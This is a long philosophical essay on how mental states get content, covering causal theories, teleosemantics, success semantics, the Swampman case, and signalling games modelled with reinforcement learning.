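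Another of Boghossian's arguments also loses most of its force when applied to a cell in the retina. He imagines a substance, ABC, that differs from water only in gravitational fields so strong that no human could survive in them. Since we could never tell the two apart, a causal theory implies that "water" refers to both. Fodor responded by requiring that a symbol's referent has actually caused some of its uses, which excludes ABC if it exists only on Pluto. But Boghossian pointed out that traces of ABC might exist in our lakes, and that the requirement makes it hard to explain how we have a simple concept of a unicorn. These problems are serious for a word that names a natural kind, but if two lights affect a retinal cell in exactly the same way, we can accept that its state does not distinguish between them.

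Asymmetric dependence has trouble with states that no belief mediates. Fodor kept retinal patterns out of the meaning of "cow" by arguing that, with the help of background beliefs, almost any pattern could lead to a thought of cows. Without mediating beliefs, only a short, definite list of patterns can produce the state. Fodor therefore has no reply, for the very states that escape Boghossian's argument, to the objection that they represent patterns at the retina rather than distant objects. It is plausible that a retinal cell represents only light at the retina, but less plausible that simple states deeper in the brain represent nothing farther away when they guide an animal towards food or away from a predator.

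The disjunction problem also remains. The receptors in our skin that respond to cold also respond to menthol, which is why peppermint feels cool. No belief is involved, and menthol's effect is not noise, since it acts on the receptor as regularly as cold does. Under a statistical rule, the receptor would represent whichever has the stronger effect on it, so the answer might change with the dose. Asymmetric dependence does not clearly favour cold either, because nothing guarantees that menthol would stop acting on the receptor if cold did. Most people would still call the feeling of cold after a peppermint an illusion, probably because they assume that the receptor is there to respond to cold, which is a claim about its function.

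## Selected functions

Cold and menthol both set off the cold receptors in our skin, but only cold helps to explain why we have them. Ancestors whose receptors responded to cold could seek shelter before they froze, whereas detecting menthol probably didn't benefit them. Responding to cold is therefore the receptors' function, in one common biological sense of the word. Teleosemantics is the view that functions of this kind determine what mental states are about.

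On the account most teleosemanticists prefer, an item's function is the effect that explains why natural selection, learning or some similar process kept items of its kind. Kidneys filter waste from the blood and also add to an animal's weight, but only the filtering explains why animals have kidneys. Since an item's function depends on what earlier items did, an item can have a function that it cannot perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it no longer can. Teleosemanticists explain misrepresentation in a similar way. If a state has the function of occurring when a horse is there, and a cow at dusk triggers it, the state is in error by a standard that no interpreter supplied.

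Defining representation in terms of function can be circular, because some functions depend on intentions. A computer's trackpad is for moving the cursor because its designers meant it to do that, and their intentions have content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, functions that depend on intentions cannot ground original content. Functions that come from natural selection avoid this problem, because organisms that leave more offspring become more common without anyone choosing them.

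The phrase "items of its kind" may contain a smaller circle. A malformed heart that cannot pump still counts as a heart, apparently because pumping is its function. But it has that function only because earlier hearts pumped, so we first need to know which earlier things were hearts. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Bence Nanay for this worry and reports a reply by Karen Neander and Alexander Rosenberg. They trace a line of descent through the mechanisms of inheritance, then divide it wherever selection for some effect starts or stops. The line leading to a penguin's flippers includes wings selected for flight, but selection for flight stopped long ago, so flippers are not for flying. This procedure does not require classifying anything by its function.

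### Producers and consumers

In the 1980s, the philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed versions of teleosemantics in which a state's content depends on how a system uses it. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, states a standard version that is close to Millikan's. A state R has the content C if and only if:

1. R lies between a producer, which makes R, and a consumer, which acts on it, and the two cooperate by means of a range of "mediating representations (all specified non-intentionally)".
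2. The producer's function is to make R when C obtains.
3. C is the condition, specific to R, that explains why the behaviour R prompted in the consumer succeeded in the evolutionary past.

Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates the idea with monkeys that have three alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up in response to the eagle call, and look down in response to the snake call. The caller is the producer and the hearer is the consumer. Looking down helps the hearer survive if a snake is nearby, so the snake call's truth condition is that a snake is nearby.

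Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, the frog's visual system goes into a certain state, and its prey-catching mechanism responds by shooting out the tongue. The state's content depends on the mechanism's function, which is to feed the frog, because that is why selection kept it. Snapping fed frogs in the past only when there was food in front of them, so the state means something like "food here now". Oxygen and gravity were also necessary, but the words "specific to R" exclude them because they were there whether or not the state occurred.

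This definition avoids several of the problems that causal theories face. The frog's state represents the distant food rather than light or retinal patterns, because only the food feeds the frog. The state need not be a reliable sign of food, as long as snapping succeeded often enough for selection to favour it. The definition also implies that a predator misrepresents droneflies when it avoids them because they look like bees. This holds even if droneflies set off its state more reliably than bees do, because avoiding harmless flies never benefited its ancestors.

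### A dance that no bee has performed before

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a "waggle dance". The angle of the dance relative to gravity matches the angle at which the other bees should fly relative to the sun, and the number of waggles varies with the distance. Suppose a bee performs a combination of angle and waggles that no bee has performed before. No consumer has ever responded to this dance, so there are no past successes to explain, and the definition seems to give it no content. But the other bees still fly to a definite place, and if there is no nectar there, the dance was surely wrong.

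Teleosemanticists reply that selection did not favour each dance separately. It favoured mechanisms that produce and use a whole range of dances, and these mechanisms helped bees to feed when the dances matched the places by a certain rule. If θ is the angle of the dance and n is the number of waggles, the rule is roughly

$$(\theta, n) \;\mapsto\; \text{nectar at angle } \theta \text{ from the sun and distance } d(n)$$

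where d(n) is the distance that bees fly after a dance with n waggles. The rule assigns a place to every combination, including new ones. Artiga notes that Millikan suspects nearly all representations are new in this way. Even an alarm call means that there is danger now, and no earlier call was about this moment.

Other rules fit the history equally well. One such rule agrees with the first about every dance so far but puts the nectar in the opposite direction for the new dance. Dretske's learning period has a similar problem, since "horse by day" fits the record as well as "horse" does. But the definition refers to what explains the past successes, not just to the record of them. One process in the follower bees turned the angle of each dance into a direction of flight. The same process will turn the new angle into a direction, and the flight will succeed only if there is nectar that way.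 This solution works well for bees because one mechanism handles old and new dances alike. It would be less convincing for an animal that handled each new signal by some new process.

### The word in the defining clause

The first clause of the standard definition contains the word "representations", a form of the word being defined. According to the remark in brackets, we could specify the same states in other terms, so we need to check whether we can.

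In the later paper, which defines a representation by a sender and a receiver with suitable functions, Artiga drops the word and writes of "an intermediate state within a sender-receiver system". Such a system is a pair of mechanisms in which the output of the first is the input of the second. "Sender" and "receiver" are only labels for these mechanisms and don't imply communication. "Cooperating" is also replaceable. Two mechanisms cooperate, in the relevant sense, if the contribution of each helps to explain why selection kept the other.

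The revised clause might exclude too little. The pancreas releases insulin when there is a lot of sugar in the blood, and muscle and liver respond by storing sugar. Selection shaped both the release and the response. Under the revised clause, insulin therefore represents high blood sugar, and insulin from a tumour can misrepresent blood sugar as high. Many people would say that insulin merely regulates blood sugar and represents nothing. If the word "representations" was in the original clause to exclude cases like this, the definition relied on the concept it was meant to define and was circular. If not, we can remove the word without loss, but insulin counts as a representation.

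Many teleosemanticists would accept this generous result. Tyler Burge is the best-known critic who thinks teleosemantics counts far too many states as representations. A defender who agrees with him can add further conditions, as long as they are non-intentional. In Nicholas Shea's later theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a system must produce its outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this condition, while one that also closes them when the light changes just about meets it. Insulin might still qualify, since the pancreas also responds to hormones from the gut. Some critics find Shea's condition too weak, but being too generous does not make a definition circular.

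### Fly, food or small dark thing

Teleosemanticists disagree about what the frog's state means. Jerry Fodor assumed, for the sake of argument, that all the flies in the frog's environment, and nothing else, are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things would then have benefited frogs equally, so we could describe the function of the frog's detector either way. But when someone flicks a dark pellet past the frog, its state is false if it means "fly" and true if it means "small dark moving thing". If we settle the matter by choosing a description, the content depends on our interpretation after all.

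The problem remains even if the overlap is imperfect, because selection favours whole chains of effects. In Neander's example, a new form of haemoglobin spreads through a herd of antelopes. It takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelopes climb higher to richer summer pasture, so they become healthier and leave more offspring. All these effects help to explain why the haemoglobin spread. The frog's detector likewise helped frogs by responding to small dark moving things, which led frogs to catch them and so be fed.

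Neander's own theory bases content on the start of the chain. The frog's visual system was never sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for that sensitivity. The content is therefore "small, dark and moving". To exclude the light that reaches the eye, she adds that selection favoured the response to light because this was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. "Means" can be read here without presupposing a purpose, as a claim about which effect explains the selection of which. On this theory the frog makes no mistake about the pellet, but it can still misrepresent things, as when a frog with damage to the thalamus, a relay station in the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

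For Millikan, the content depends on what the consumer needs, which is food. Paul Pietroski tested this answer with an imaginary species, the kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. By Millikan's account, the state means that there are no snorf here. Pietroski objects that the kimu may be unable to recognise a snorf, and would run to join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag among them. Millikan accepts the result, replying that a state need not represent what causes it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could not represent anything as food, because nutritional value is invisible.

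Millikan's account also seems to make content too specific. Frogs did not benefit from eating infected flies, or from catching healthy ones when a crow was nearby. So the condition that explains past success appears to be "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that the frog's visual system cannot have the function of producing a state with that content, because nothing that reaches the eye carries information about infections. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on the kind of information that her emphasis on consumers seemed to make unnecessary.

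Neander and Millikan each select a content by a rule that doesn't mention content, but it is hard to justify one rule over the other. Neander argues that her rule gives the contents scientists need to explain how frogs see, while others defend Millikan's because it makes better sense of the animal's behaviour. Using these explanatory purposes as evidence for a rule is harmless, but if they make the rule true, the definition of content depends on the theorist's purposes.

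Bergman proposes accepting that some contents are indeterminate. He compares this to vagueness. No exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, but some people are clearly bald. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether the frog's state means "food" or "small dark thing", although it clearly doesn't mean "heron". This is plausible for an animal as simple as a frog. Bergman argues that the indeterminacy need not extend to human beliefs and desires, where it would be hard to accept because people can wonder whether a small dark thing is food.

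Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further and hold that teleosemantics explains only a relation to the world that falls short of content. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, find two demands in this objection: that contents be true or false, and that they be "intensional", which means that they can differ even when they apply to the same things, as "fly" and "small dark thing" do in Fodor's example. A state can meet the first demand without meeting the second. If the frog's state occurs when nothing is in front of the frog, it is false on every reading, even if nothing determines which reading is correct.

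### Explaining success by success

Even a definition of representation in satisfactory terms can yield explanations that only restate what they are meant to explain, as when we say that the rat found its food because its state "represented" food. Peter Godfrey-Smith raised this problem for teleosemantics in 1996, and Shea developed it in 2007. Saying that the frog caught its prey because its state was true seems to mean only that conditions were right for snapping to succeed. Shea compares this to Molière's joke that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep.

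Shea allows that the explanation has some content, since it rules out sheer luck and help from another animal, and it places this catch in a familiar pattern. But it does not explain why acting on a true state leads to success.

His remedy was "infotel-semantics", which adds information to the standard definition. A state R carries information about C if, within some region and period, R makes C more likely, and does so for a natural reason that holds across cases:

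$$P(C \mid R) > P(C \mid \text{not } R)$$

Shea keeps the condition about past success. He also requires that R carry information about C by correlating with it, and that their past correlation help explain why the system exists. Correlation is not defined in terms of success, so adding it is supposed to give the explanation the substance it lacked.

One clause of Shea's definition requires every other representation in the range to meet the remaining conditions as well. Those conditions concern correlations, evolutionary history and past success. The apparent circularity is harmless because we can check whether each state meets them without knowing which states are representations.

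Artiga argues that such weak information cannot explain what Shea wants it to explain. One signal can carry this information about several things. A fin whale's low call makes it more likely that the caller is male, that it is the breeding season and that there is little sea ice nearby. In a harder case, female *Photinus* fireflies flash to attract males, and predatory fireflies of another species imitate the flash and eat the males that come. When a male sees a flash, his brain state raises the probability of both a mate and a predator. It is hard to see how carrying information about both could explain why he found a mate. Moreover, a false state carries the same information as a true one of the same type, so the information cannot explain why one led to success and the other did not. If only true states carried information, no false state could satisfy Shea's definition, which was the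 problem with Dretske's strict condition.

Shea can partly answer this by saying that the presence of a mate explains the male's success, and that the correlation explains why it was no accident that a mate was there when the male approached. This adds something to the standard account, but any biologist could cite the same correlation without using the word "represents".

Artiga also returns to the example of the new dance. If a bee performs a dance only once and there is no nectar at the corresponding place, that dance has never correlated with nectar there. By Shea's definition, the dance then means nothing and so cannot be false. This objection seems less serious, because Shea could require a correlation between the whole range of dances and the whole range of places, just as the standard theory uses a rule for the whole range.

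Artiga's defence of the standard view depends mainly on the difference between past and present. A power to cause sleep includes the sleep that we want to explain, whereas content depends only on earlier successes and so does not include the present one. He compares this with biologists' distinction between adaptive traits, which are useful now, and adaptations, which selection favoured in the past. Elephants' tusks are an adaptation, but they are no longer adaptive where hunters kill elephants for ivory. We explain hardly anything by saying that animals with a trait survive because it is adaptive, but calling the trait an adaptation makes a claim about history that could be true even if the trait now does harm.

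He adds that a true belief has two parts, the belief and the fact that makes it true. History gives the frog's state the content "food", and the food that is there now makes it true. Neither depends on the present success. He applies the same reasoning to past successes, each of which could depend on a content that earlier successes had fixed. The series must have begun with snaps that fed frogs without any help from content, since there was no history yet. This is not an objection, because a base clause is not supposed to presuppose what it explains.

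Shea had anticipated the appeal to history, and denied that it makes the explanation more substantial. Shea and Artiga each seem partly right. Artiga shows that the explanation is not circular, because no event explains itself. But this particular catch happened because light from a fly reached the frog's eye and the resulting state moved the tongue to the right place. The successes of earlier frogs explain why this frog has a mechanism that works like that, but given the mechanism, they add nothing to the explanation of the catch. Content as teleosemantics defines it is therefore a more direct explanation of how the animal came to be built to act on the state than of any one success.

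### Beliefs and desires

Success semantics is a related theory that does not rely on evolutionary history. J. T. Whyte developed it in the early 1990s from an idea of the philosopher Frank Ramsey. *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017), a thesis defending the theory, describes a circularity that threatens it. According to the theory, a state is a belief that P if it tends to combine with the agent's desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if P were true. This explains the content of beliefs in terms of the content of desires. But the obvious account of desire is that a state is a desire for S if it tends to cause behaviour that would bring about S if the agent's beliefs were true, which explains the content of desires in terms of the content of beliefs.

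Someone's walk to the fridge fits a desire for beer and a belief that there is beer in the fridge, but it fits a desire for milk and a belief that there is milk in the fridge equally well. Each clause is satisfied as long as the belief and the desire match. More behaviour would exclude this pair, but the clauses would still constrain only how beliefs and desires fit together. The definition on which two states represent if each interprets the other has a similar problem.

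Whyte tried to supply a base clause by saying that a basic desire is for whatever satisfies it. Something satisfies a desire, on his account, if it makes the desire go away and reinforces the behaviour that led up to this. Reinforcement is a change in how likely the behaviour is to recur, so the clause does not mention beliefs. Shojaeenejad objects that imitation chocolate with the right taste, smell and crunch would satisfy a desire for chocolate just as well as real chocolate. The clause therefore implies that the desire is for chocolate or a perfect imitation, which is the disjunction problem again.

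His own proposal starts from "immediate" desires for experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste. Anything that produces the taste satisfies the desire, so a fake cannot merely seem to satisfy it. Immediate desires fix the content of a first level of beliefs, which fix the content of further desires, which fix the content of further beliefs, and so on. This has the same structure as the rule for powers, and it is not circular if the base clause is sound.

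Chandler objected that Whyte's appeal to basic desires leaves other desires unexplained. A belief can combine with many desires, and we need to know what all of them are for to apply the clause for belief. Shojaeenejad's levels answer this objection if immediate desires can fix the content of the first beliefs by themselves. But if those desires are only for tastes and feelings, the beliefs need only be true enough to produce those experiences. A belief that there is chocolate in the cupboard would satisfy the desire no better than a belief that there is chocolate or a perfect imitation there. Also, if a chocolate-like taste is an experience that represents chocolate, the base clause already relies on content, so Shojaeenejad has to identify the experience in some other way, perhaps by the state of the brain.

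Papineau avoids the circularity by using selected functions instead. In his theory, a desire is for the effect that explains why selection or learning favoured the ability to form it. A belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires it works with. Imitation chocolate therefore doesn't satisfy the desire for chocolate if sugar and fat are what made that desire useful. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, critics point to desires that could not have been favoured for producing what they are for. A desire for sunny weather has never made the sun shine, and a desire to bury a broken phone under a magnolia never benefited anyone's ancestors. Papineau could reply that such desires are new combinations of concepts that got their content from simpler beliefs and desires. This would again be a base clause with further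 steps, but no one has yet worked out those steps in convincing detail.

### Optimisation and Swampman

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles in a swamp produces an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, talks to Davidson's friends, who notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so nothing in him has a selected function. By the standard definition, he therefore has no beliefs, and the sounds he makes are not about anything. Most people find this very hard to believe. It is even harder to believe if Swampman is conscious. When he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that is already a state with content.

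Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken. If content is by nature a matter of history, a Swampman with thoughts is like water that is not H₂O, imaginable but impossible. Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, argues that the case is no objection at all. He treats teleosemantics as a scientific reduction of belief as it exists in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte replies that anyone who admits that a thinking Swampman is possible cannot claim to have reduced content to selection. That seems right if the aim is to say what content is, because a theory that covers only actual cases might describe something that merely accompanies content in the actual world.

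In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski drops the emphasis on biology and proposes that a thing means what it has been optimised to reflect. This definition would be circular if "reflect" meant "represent accurately". But it could mean only that the thing carries information about something else by correlating with it. The optimisation would then determine which of the thing's many correlations gives it its meaning.

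A more serious worry is that the optimiser may be a mind, such as a cartographer whose goals determine which features of a city her map has to fit. Those goals have content too. The reply is that some optimisation needs no mind. In Demski's example, an algorithm optimised a language model, people optimised the algorithm, and evolution optimised people. Natural selection could thus provide the base clause, and the contents that depend on minds would be derived. But Demski doesn't want to write evolution into the definition, and he doubts that the distinction between original and derived content is worth much.

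Demski also distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is optimised in the historical sense if a process of optimisation made it what it is, and in the structural sense if it is as one would predict had it been optimised, whatever its past. Swampman's thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense. Demski accepts that the structural reading also gives meaning to gas molecules that happen to spell out "1+1=2", as some will somewhere in the universe. On the historical reading, neither the gas nor, at first, Swampman's thoughts have meaning. Demski suggests that the thoughts would soon acquire it as Swampman's brain adjusted them to what he saw. Many teleosemanticists could say the same, since they hold that learning, as well as evolution, can give rise to functions.

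The structural reading may also presuppose an interpreter. If a state's meaning depends on what some observer would find it useful to predict, the definition includes that observer, whose predictions are themselves representations. Demski could reply that the pattern is there whether or not anyone uses it to make predictions. A commenter on his post suggests distinguishing Swampman from the gas by their mechanisms instead of their history. Swampman, like us, has mechanisms that produce states and others that act on them, while no mechanism produces the message in the gas or does anything with it. The commenter admits that without a history, it may be unclear which of several possible consumers of a state determines its content.

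Nanay avoids the need for a history by holding that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's states can then have content from the start, because it would help him if they carried information about holes in the ground. But Nanay can't use Artiga's answer to the charge of circularity, which was that content depends only on past success. If a state is about holes because carrying information about them would help its owner survive, then saying that Swampman survived because his state was correctly about a hole explains rather little.

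## Signals that gain meaning from no prior meaning

The standard teleosemantic definition starts from a producer and a consumer that selection has already fitted to each other. Signalling games model mathematically how this fit could arise when the signals that pass between the two mechanisms mean nothing at first. A sender observes which of several states the world is in and sends one of several signals. A receiver observes the signal but not the world, and then acts. Both get a payoff that depends on how well the act suits the state. No signal is tied to a state at the start, so any content the signals acquire must come from the play of the game or from something the modeller built in.

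### From expectations to reinforcement

David Lewis introduced signalling games in *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals can have conventional meanings without people having agreed on them in an earlier language. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, note that Lewis assumed rational players with common knowledge. On his account, a lookout hangs up two lanterns for an attack by sea because he expects the militia to take them that way, and he expects this partly because he thinks they expect him to use that signal. This is a reasonable account of derived content, but it cannot supply the base clause because expectations are themselves representations.

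Brian Skyrms, another American philosopher, kept the game but replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning. The model then requires only that successful behaviour becomes more common. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, point out that the receiver need not know the possible states of the world, and that the players need not be aware that they are communicating.

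### The smallest game

The smallest game has two equally likely states, two signals, A and B, and two acts. Both players get 1 if the act has the same number as the state, and 0 otherwise. The sender has four possible rules: send A in state 1 and B in state 2, do the reverse, always send A, or always send B. The receiver also has four rules for responding to the signals, so there are 16 pairs of rules. In 12 of them, at least one player ignores what it observes, so the act is unrelated to the state and succeeds half the time. In two pairs, both players respond to what they observe, but their rules are mismatched and the act is always wrong. In the remaining two, which philosophers call signalling systems, the act is always right. A goes with state 1 in one of these systems and with state 2 in the other, so which signal has which meaning is arbitrary.

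Hu and colleagues describe how two simple learners could arrive at a signalling system. The sender has an urn for each state, containing balls marked with signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls marked with acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on it. Both then put their balls back. If the act fits the state, each also adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn.

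Suppose that in the first round the world is in state 1, the sender draws A and the receiver draws act 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now has two A balls and one B ball, so it will send A with probability 2/3 in state 1 and still with probability 1/2 in state 2. The probability that the world is in state 1, given signal A, has therefore changed:

$$P(1 \mid A) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} = \frac47 \approx 0.57$$

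The table continues the example for four more rounds. Its last column gives the pointwise information that A carries about state 1, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of state 1's probability given A to its original probability of 1/2.

| Round | State | Signal | Act | Success | Probability of state 1 given A | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0 |
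| 1 | 1 | A | 1 | Yes | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 2 | A | 1 | No | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 2 | B | 2 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1 | A | 1 | Yes | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 2 | B | 2 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.58 |

After five rounds, the chance of success has risen from 1/2 to 5/8, so the players are more likely to succeed in the same way again. If they reach a signalling system, the probability of state 1 given A becomes 1, and A carries exactly one bit. If the players had first succeeded with B in state 1, the signals would probably have ended up with the opposite meanings. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, follows Skyrms in describing this as the creation of information "ex nihilo" (out of nothing). That is true of the link between signals and states, but the states, the payoffs and the players' ability to respond to differences existed from the start.

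### When signalling evolves

Most evolutionary versions of the game use the "replicator dynamics", in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, reports that in the smallest game, almost every starting mixture of the 16 strategies leads to a signalling system. Average payoff rises along every path, so the population cannot cycle, and every equilibrium other than a signalling system is unstable. According to Hu and colleagues, Argiento and others proved in 2009 that reinforcement learners, modelled with urns, also eventually reach a one-to-one match between states and signals in this game.

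These results depend on the two states being equally likely. If state 1 occurs 90 per cent of the time, a receiver that always performs act 1 succeeds 90 per cent of the time without using the signal. If half the senders always send A and the other half always send B, a new receiver that responds differently to the two signals succeeds only half the time, so selection works against it. The population can therefore settle on a "pooling" equilibrium, in which signals carry no information. Skyrms reports that a little mutation, at equal rates in senders and receivers, makes this equilibrium unstable if the more likely state has a probability below about 0.78. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, it is always unstable. Signalling about a rare state can also evolve when that state matters a great deal, such as when a predator is present.

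With three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, populations can get stuck using signals that only partly distinguish the states. The sender may send A in both state 1 and state 2, and use B and C interchangeably in state 3. The receiver responds to A sometimes with act 1 and sometimes with act 2, so the players succeed two-thirds of the time. In simulations by Kevin Zollman, 4.7 per cent of trials ended this way and the rest ended in signalling systems. Other simulations, with mutation rates of 1 or 0.1 per cent, always ended very close to a signalling system. Hu and colleagues proved that urn learners can also settle on synonyms, like B and C, or on one signal for several states, like A, even when there are enough signals for each state to have its own.

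Skyrms wrote in 1996 that the emergence of meaning was a "moral certainty", and he later admitted, "I was wrong." But these failures concern how often signals become informative, and a base clause needs only some cases in which they do. The smallest game is such a case, because its signals carry no information at first and later come to carry some, unless the description of the game already contains the content it is meant to explain.

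### The list of states and payoffs

Some of the vocabulary is easy to replace. "The sender observes state 1" can mean just that state 1 causes the sender to draw from one urn and not the other. A payoff can be extra offspring, or any outcome that strengthens the behaviour that led to it. Neither kind of payoff requires anyone to judge the act correct, so the model doesn't need a teacher like the one in Dretske's learning period.

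The list of states is a bigger problem. A modeller who lists "snake" and "leopard" will conclude that a monkey's call means "snake", while one who lists "long thin thing" and "large spotted thing" will conclude that the same call means "long thin thing". Shea and colleagues report that William Harms similarly worried about whether we can divide the world into states objectively. Harms therefore described signalling games without external states, using only the states of the sender's senses and the payoffs that follow them. This removes the modeller's division of the world but makes it harder to see how a signal could be about anything beyond the sender's senses.

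Payoffs can partly determine which situations the list should separate. Suppose a modeller splits "snake" into "snake on a Tuesday" and "snake on another day". The same act yields the payoff whatever the day, and the sender calls whatever the day, so the finer list makes no difference to how the monkeys learn. Two situations need separate entries only if different acts yield payoffs in them, and that does not depend on the modeller's vocabulary. However, this test cannot separate "snake" from "long thin thing" if the two always occur together, so signalling games share teleosemantics' difficulty with the frog that snaps at small dark things.

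Shea and colleagues discuss a case in which how we list the states matters even when we know all the payoffs. A sender uses one signal in states 1 and 2. The receiver's response benefits the sender only in state 1 and the receiver only in state 2, so they never both gain in the same state. We could give them a shared interest by counting "state 1 or state 2" as one state, but Shea and colleagues have no rule for merging states that would not also turn every partly informative signal into a perfect signal of some broader state. In cases like this, the content we ascribe seems to depend on how we list the states, as it depended on the list of candidate contents in Usher's account.

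### Reports, instructions and lies

In a signalling system, signal A goes with both state 1 and act 1. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, note that signals often carry information about both states and acts. We could therefore read A either as a report that the world is in state 1 or as an instruction to perform act 1. The difference between these readings matters when a player makes a mistake. If the sender sends A in state 2 and the receiver performs act 1, the report is false but the receiver has obeyed the instruction. If the sender sends A in state 1 and the receiver performs act 2, the report is true but the receiver has disobeyed. We can distinguish these failures by which player broke its rule, without choosing between the readings. So it seems best to accept that A is both a report and an instruction.

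But a departure from a rule assumes a standard, and information alone does not provide one. Some birds give false predator alarms to scatter rivals and eat the rivals' food. These alarms raise the disjunction problem again. Skyrms and Barrett observe that if an alarm means whatever it carries information about, it means something like "predator present or I'm fooling you" and can never be false.

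One solution is to take the standard from the payoffs. Shea and colleagues define a signal's "functional content" in addition to its informational content. Roughly, the functional content is the state or states in which the response to the signal makes both players better off than they would be without signalling, and so helps to keep the signal in use. In one of their examples, males of high and low quality display to females. A female gets 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality male, and 1 from refusing. A male gets 2 if he mates and 1 if he does not, but displaying lowers his payoff by 1/4 if he is high-quality and by 1/2 if he is low-quality.

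At one equilibrium, high-quality males always display, low-quality males sometimes do, and females accept a displaying male half the time. A displaying male is equally likely to be of either quality, so the information in the display does not rule out either state. But both parties do better than they would without signalling only when the male is high-quality. The functional content of the display is therefore "high quality", and a low-quality male who displays sends a false signal. The definition has gaps, because it gives no functional content to costly signals that match the states but leave both players worse off than if they did not signal, as happens at some equilibria of other games.

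Skyrms and Barrett look instead at situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. They take the meaning of the *Photinus* firefly's flash from encounters that end in mating, which benefit both sides. The predators' imitation would therefore be false even if predators sent most of the flashes. In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which each state has its own signal. Skyrms and Barrett object that this can give strange results when a population is stuck partway to such an equilibrium. A signal that the sender uses only in state 3 could mean "state 2" because the nearest such equilibrium assigns it to state 2.

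All three proposals allow signals to be false, and they define the standard for falsehood using payoffs, frequencies and equilibria rather than meaning or honesty. They disagree about some cases, but Skyrms and Barrett do not think one account has to be right in every detail. This tolerance suits biologists who want a useful way to describe animal signals. It is less satisfactory if we expect a definition to identify a single fact about what each signal means. Shea and colleagues allow that the contents they define may be only "precursors to real semantic properties".

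### The charge that use presupposes content

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that the main philosophical theories cannot explain how a physical system first came to represent anything. The argument is not about every state that carries information, since smoke carries information about fire. Wu is interested in states with three marks:

1. The state stands for some target, and what it stands for helps to make it the state it is.
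2. The system uses the state in ways that are sensitive to what it is about.
3. The state can be incorrect, and its incorrectness is a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in the judgment of an observer.

Such states typically also support inference and combine into more complex states, but Wu does not make this a requirement.

Every theory leaves something unexplained. Classical geneticists, for example, used genes to explain inheritance but could not explain the genes themselves, whose chemistry was a matter for another inquiry. Wu objects to a more specific problem, a "vicious presupposition", in which the unexplained starting point already includes the kind of thing whose first appearance the theory is supposed to explain. Wu compares this to explaining how the first replicator arose by appealing to genetic replication.

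Wu accepts that natural selection does not presuppose content, but argues that teleosemantics viciously presupposes it in its account of use. In this theory, selection gives a state content only if the state belongs to a system that uses it to guide behaviour. According to Wu, this organised use is already representational, so a theory that starts from it cannot explain the first representation. Explaining how the system acquired this organisation would presuppose more organisation of the same kind, and so on. Calling the organisation innate only moves the question to the animal's ancestors. Wu makes a similar charge against four other approaches, including the language of thought and theories on which the brain predicts its sensory input.

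Wu derives two conditions that an adequate theory must meet. First, it must not use any concept whose role in the explanation presupposes that the system had representations before the transition. Second, using only concepts that pass this test, it must make the transition intelligible, so that it does not seem arbitrary. Wu thinks none of the five approaches, which do not include signalling games, meets the first condition, but invites counterexamples.

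The urn model is a good candidate for a counterexample. At the start, the receiver draws a ball when a signal arrives, but each act is equally likely whichever signal it receives, so its behaviour is not yet sensitive to the signal, let alone to what the signal is about. That sensitivity develops during play. By the time A reliably leads to act 1, it does so because act 1 succeeded when A occurred in state 1. This transition is intelligible even though it is gradual and there may be no exact round at which A begins to represent state 1.

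Wu could reply that the receiver responds only to the physical difference between A and B, and so is never sensitive to content. But the adding machine, in which only the vehicles cause anything, also responds only to physical differences, and presumably so does the brain. If sensitivity to content requires more than a response that exists because the signal correlated with a certain state, Wu needs to say what.

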